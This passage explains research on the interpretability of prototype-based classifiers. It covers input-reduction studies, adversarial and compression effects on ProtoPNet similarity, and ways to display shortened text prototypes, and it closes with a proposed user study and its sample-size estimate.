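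Feng and colleagues tested people on 200 examples per task, all of which the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers saw the original texts and another saw the reduced ones. In a separate comparison, workers saw the original text, the reduced version and an equally short random selection of words from the original, and chose which of the two short versions they preferred.

| Task | Words left on average | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
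|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.27 | 80.6% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
| Questions about an image | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |
| Sentence pairs: the second follows | 1.50 | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| Sentence pairs: neither follows nor conflicts | 1.50 | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Sentence pairs: the second contradicts the first | 1.50 | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |

For passages, the accuracy figures are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. The word counts for sentence pairs are averaged over all three types. The program shortened only the question or the second sentence, so people still had the complete passage, image or first sentence, but their accuracy usually fell sharply. The model's answers stayed the same by design. On most tasks, people preferred the reduced text to random words only about half the time.

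Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer on normal inputs, but includes no examples on which it should be unsure. In one example, a passage describes where two football teams practised, and the question is about the Broncos. Input reduction deletes "Broncos" first. A person can then no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays at around 0.9.

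Longer training doesn't seem to be the cause, because Feng and colleagues found similar results with versions of a model saved earlier in training. The leftover words aren't entirely arbitrary. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences to a different model, it made the same prediction in 81.3% of cases. Perhaps both models had learned patterns in the dataset that people don't know about.

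As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to give uncertain predictions on reduced texts. Reduced questions about passages then kept 4.97 words on average instead of 2.27, and people's accuracy on them rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. The models' own accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. In the example about Tesla, the reduced question became "spend Astor money on ?", which most people could answer. Training on randomly shortened texts didn't have this effect.

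Shortened prototypes are less vulnerable to this problem because they must stay close to the prototype's vector, whereas input reduction only has to preserve the predicted class. In the toy example, if a classifier labels a text a complaint whenever the second number in its vector is below −0.5, input reduction could shorten "the pizza is good but slow" to "slow". But "slow" is 1.02 from the prototype at (1, −1), so a distance threshold of 0.25 would exclude it. ProSeNet's search also deletes much less than input reduction, about a quarter of a review on average.

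The underlying cause does apply to prototypes, however. ProSeNet's training has no penalty that moves meaningless texts away from the prototypes, so the encoder may place "the was and was highly recommend" very close to one. If the encoder instead placed such a text far from every prototype, all activations would be close to zero and the classes would get nearly equal probabilities, which would reflect uncertainty about the text.

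A developer could adapt the remedy by training the encoder to give low activations to reduced inputs. This would be the opposite of Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training, which keeps the original label for incomplete texts. It would also conflict with write-back, because the new penalty would push a shortened text away from its prototype and write-back would then move the prototype back to that text. The developer would therefore have to apply the penalty before shortening the prototypes, or exclude the prototypes' texts from it.

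### Similar to the network, similar to a person

A prototype explanation also depends on the network's measure of similarity matching the reader's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether the two match in ProtoPNet, the image classifier by Chen and colleagues. They argue that the network is interpretable only if it rates two image patches as similar exactly when a person does. Their experiments on bird photographs produced counterexamples in both directions.

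In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used a network that correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype showing the head of the same species. They then added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity. It still predicted the right species, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

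The attack was repeated on 200 correctly classified images. It counted as successful if at least one of the five most active prototypes matched a different part of the image better than its original part. The success rate was 99.5% for one network and 93.0% for another. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also lowered the first network's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and the second's from 79.6% to 58.8%.

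The other experiment didn't need an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the images of half the bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained new networks on the mixed data. This could happen by accident when a developer collects images from several sources. People can hardly see the difference, but the similarity scores fell sharply when the networks received uncompressed versions of the test images. Accuracy fell too, for example from 80.2% to 44.8%. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, and the displayed prototypes didn't show this.

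Compressing randomly chosen images during training mostly solved the problem. The same type of network reached 74.7% on compressed images and 76.3% on the originals, and its similarity scores varied less, though some differences remained. Hoffmann and colleagues base their claims about what people would find similar on the printed examples, which are convincing for birds. They ran no study with participants. They consider the problem more serious for medical images, where people can't easily see that a match makes no sense.

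A text classifier could make the same mistake if most complaints in its training data came from an app that adds a date to every review. Deleting words might then be more informative than showing the whole example. If the date strongly affects the embedding, the search will tend to keep it, and a reader might wonder why. But readers who are used to odd leftovers such as "the was and" might dismiss the date as another one. Cropping an image to a smaller patch doesn't reveal compression traces in the same way, because they are spread over the whole image.

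*Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) tries to measure the gap with automated scores that estimate how much an image resembles the prototypes a network retrieves for it. Kim and Ha report that their network improves visual similarity by an average of 17% over an earlier prototype network across five datasets. These scores come from other neural networks, so they can only approximate what people would see.

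Kim and Ha also measure subclass alignment, which is whether prototypes resemble the input in ways the labels don't require. They train a network on broad categories and then test whether the prototypes it retrieves match the input's narrower category, which was never used as a label. On this measure, their network scored about twice as high as the earlier one. A version with weaker constraints on its prototypes classified images more accurately but gave somewhat worse explanations.

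Subclass alignment would also suit shortened text. A developer could train a network only on the labels "positive" and "negative" and then check whether complaints about service activate prototypes about service rather than food. The developer could repeat the check after write-back to see whether shortening had removed a prototype's subject but kept its sentiment.

### Deleting, highlighting or showing neighbours

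A developer can display only the words that the search kept, highlight them in the full review, or show several reviews whose embeddings lie near the prototype. The prototype about greasy noodles and bland sushi shows the differences:

| Display | What the reader sees | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Kept words only | "slow service greasy bland ever go back" | 7 words |
| Highlighting | The full review, with the same words in capitals | 15 words |
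| Neighbours | Four other reviews, with activations of 0.86 to 0.93 | 57 words |

A display of only the kept words is the quickest to read, and after write-back it shows exactly the text the network uses. But the reader has to guess how the words fit together, for example that "greasy" describes the noodles and that the customer won't be back.

Highlighting preserves the grammar and the original meaning, but the reader still has to read all the text, including words that the network ignores after write-back. People often use capitals for shouting in reviews, so "SLOW SERVICE" may seem angrier than what the customer wrote. Bold type would avoid this and could also mark punctuation, which has no capital form.

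Neighbours can correct a wrong impression from a single example. The kept words give "greasy" as much prominence as "slow", but all four neighbours that Ming and colleagues print for this prototype complain about the service or the staff, and only one mentions grease. A reader who saw them would probably conclude that bad service matters more and expect the prototype to respond to a rude waiter even when the food is fine.

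Showing a prototype's nearest neighbours works well if they have something obvious in common. Chen and colleagues found that the image patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. ProtoLens displays three training sentences for each prototype, which suits a vector that lies near the average of three embeddings. But neighbours can also mislead readers. If a network had learned to recognise compressed images, a prototype's nearest neighbours might all be compressed photographs of one species, and a reader would naturally think the prototype represented the species rather than the compression.

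These arguments about what each display makes possible are not based on measurements of what people do with it. A developer could also combine displays, for instance by showing the seven kept words and two short neighbours.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

An experiment could show each participant one of six displays for a given prototype:

| Display | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
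| Full review without highlighting | Baseline for all the others |
| Kept words only | With the full review: the overall effect of shortening |
| Random words from the review, equally many and in order | With the kept words: whether the search's selection helps readers |
| An unbroken run of the same length | With the kept words: the effect of grammar at equal length |
| Full review with the kept words in bold | With the full review: the effect of highlighting |
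| Three neighbours | With the full review: the effect of several examples |

The unbroken run should be the one whose embedding is nearest to the prototype. It would often be more grammatical than the scattered words, which participants could check by rating the grammar of both versions. The run may also be further from the prototype than the scattered words are, so the researchers would need to record that distance and account for it in the comparison.

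Researchers could measure reading time to check whether a shorter text saves effort, since seven disconnected words may take longer to understand than a ten-word sentence. They could also test whether the shortened text keeps the review's meaning by asking participants what the customer liked or disliked, then comparing their answers with those of people who had read the full review.

To test whether participants can predict activations, a study would show them two new reviews and ask which one activates the prototype more. The network's activations would determine the correct answer, so the study wouldn't need a majority vote. Both reviews should belong to the same class, because otherwise participants could answer by telling positive reviews from negative ones. Their activations should also differ clearly, for example by at least 0.3. Participants could also rate their confidence. A display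 that made them more confident but no more accurate would be plausible without helping them understand the network.

Write-back complicates the comparison because it changes the network. After write-back, the prototype equals the embedding of the shortened text, so the full review no longer represents it exactly. If people then do poorly with the full review, the cause might be this mismatch instead of the review's length. The researchers could run the experiment twice, once with the prototype at the embedding of the full review and once after write-back. If the kept words helped people predict both networks, the advantage would probably come from showing the shortened text.

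By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 1,250 answers per display, or 7,500 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 70% to 75% correct predictions. That would take 250 people answering 30 questions each. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same person or about the same prototype tend to be alike. Detecting an increase from 65% to 75% would take only about 330 answers per display.

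Restaurant reviews would be a sensible place to start, since anyone can judge them, but the results might not apply to specialised data. Most people can fill in the missing "won't" before "ever go back". A biologist who sees half of a protein's amino acids has far fewer clues to what is missing, so the experiment would have to be repeated with specialists and a task from their own work.
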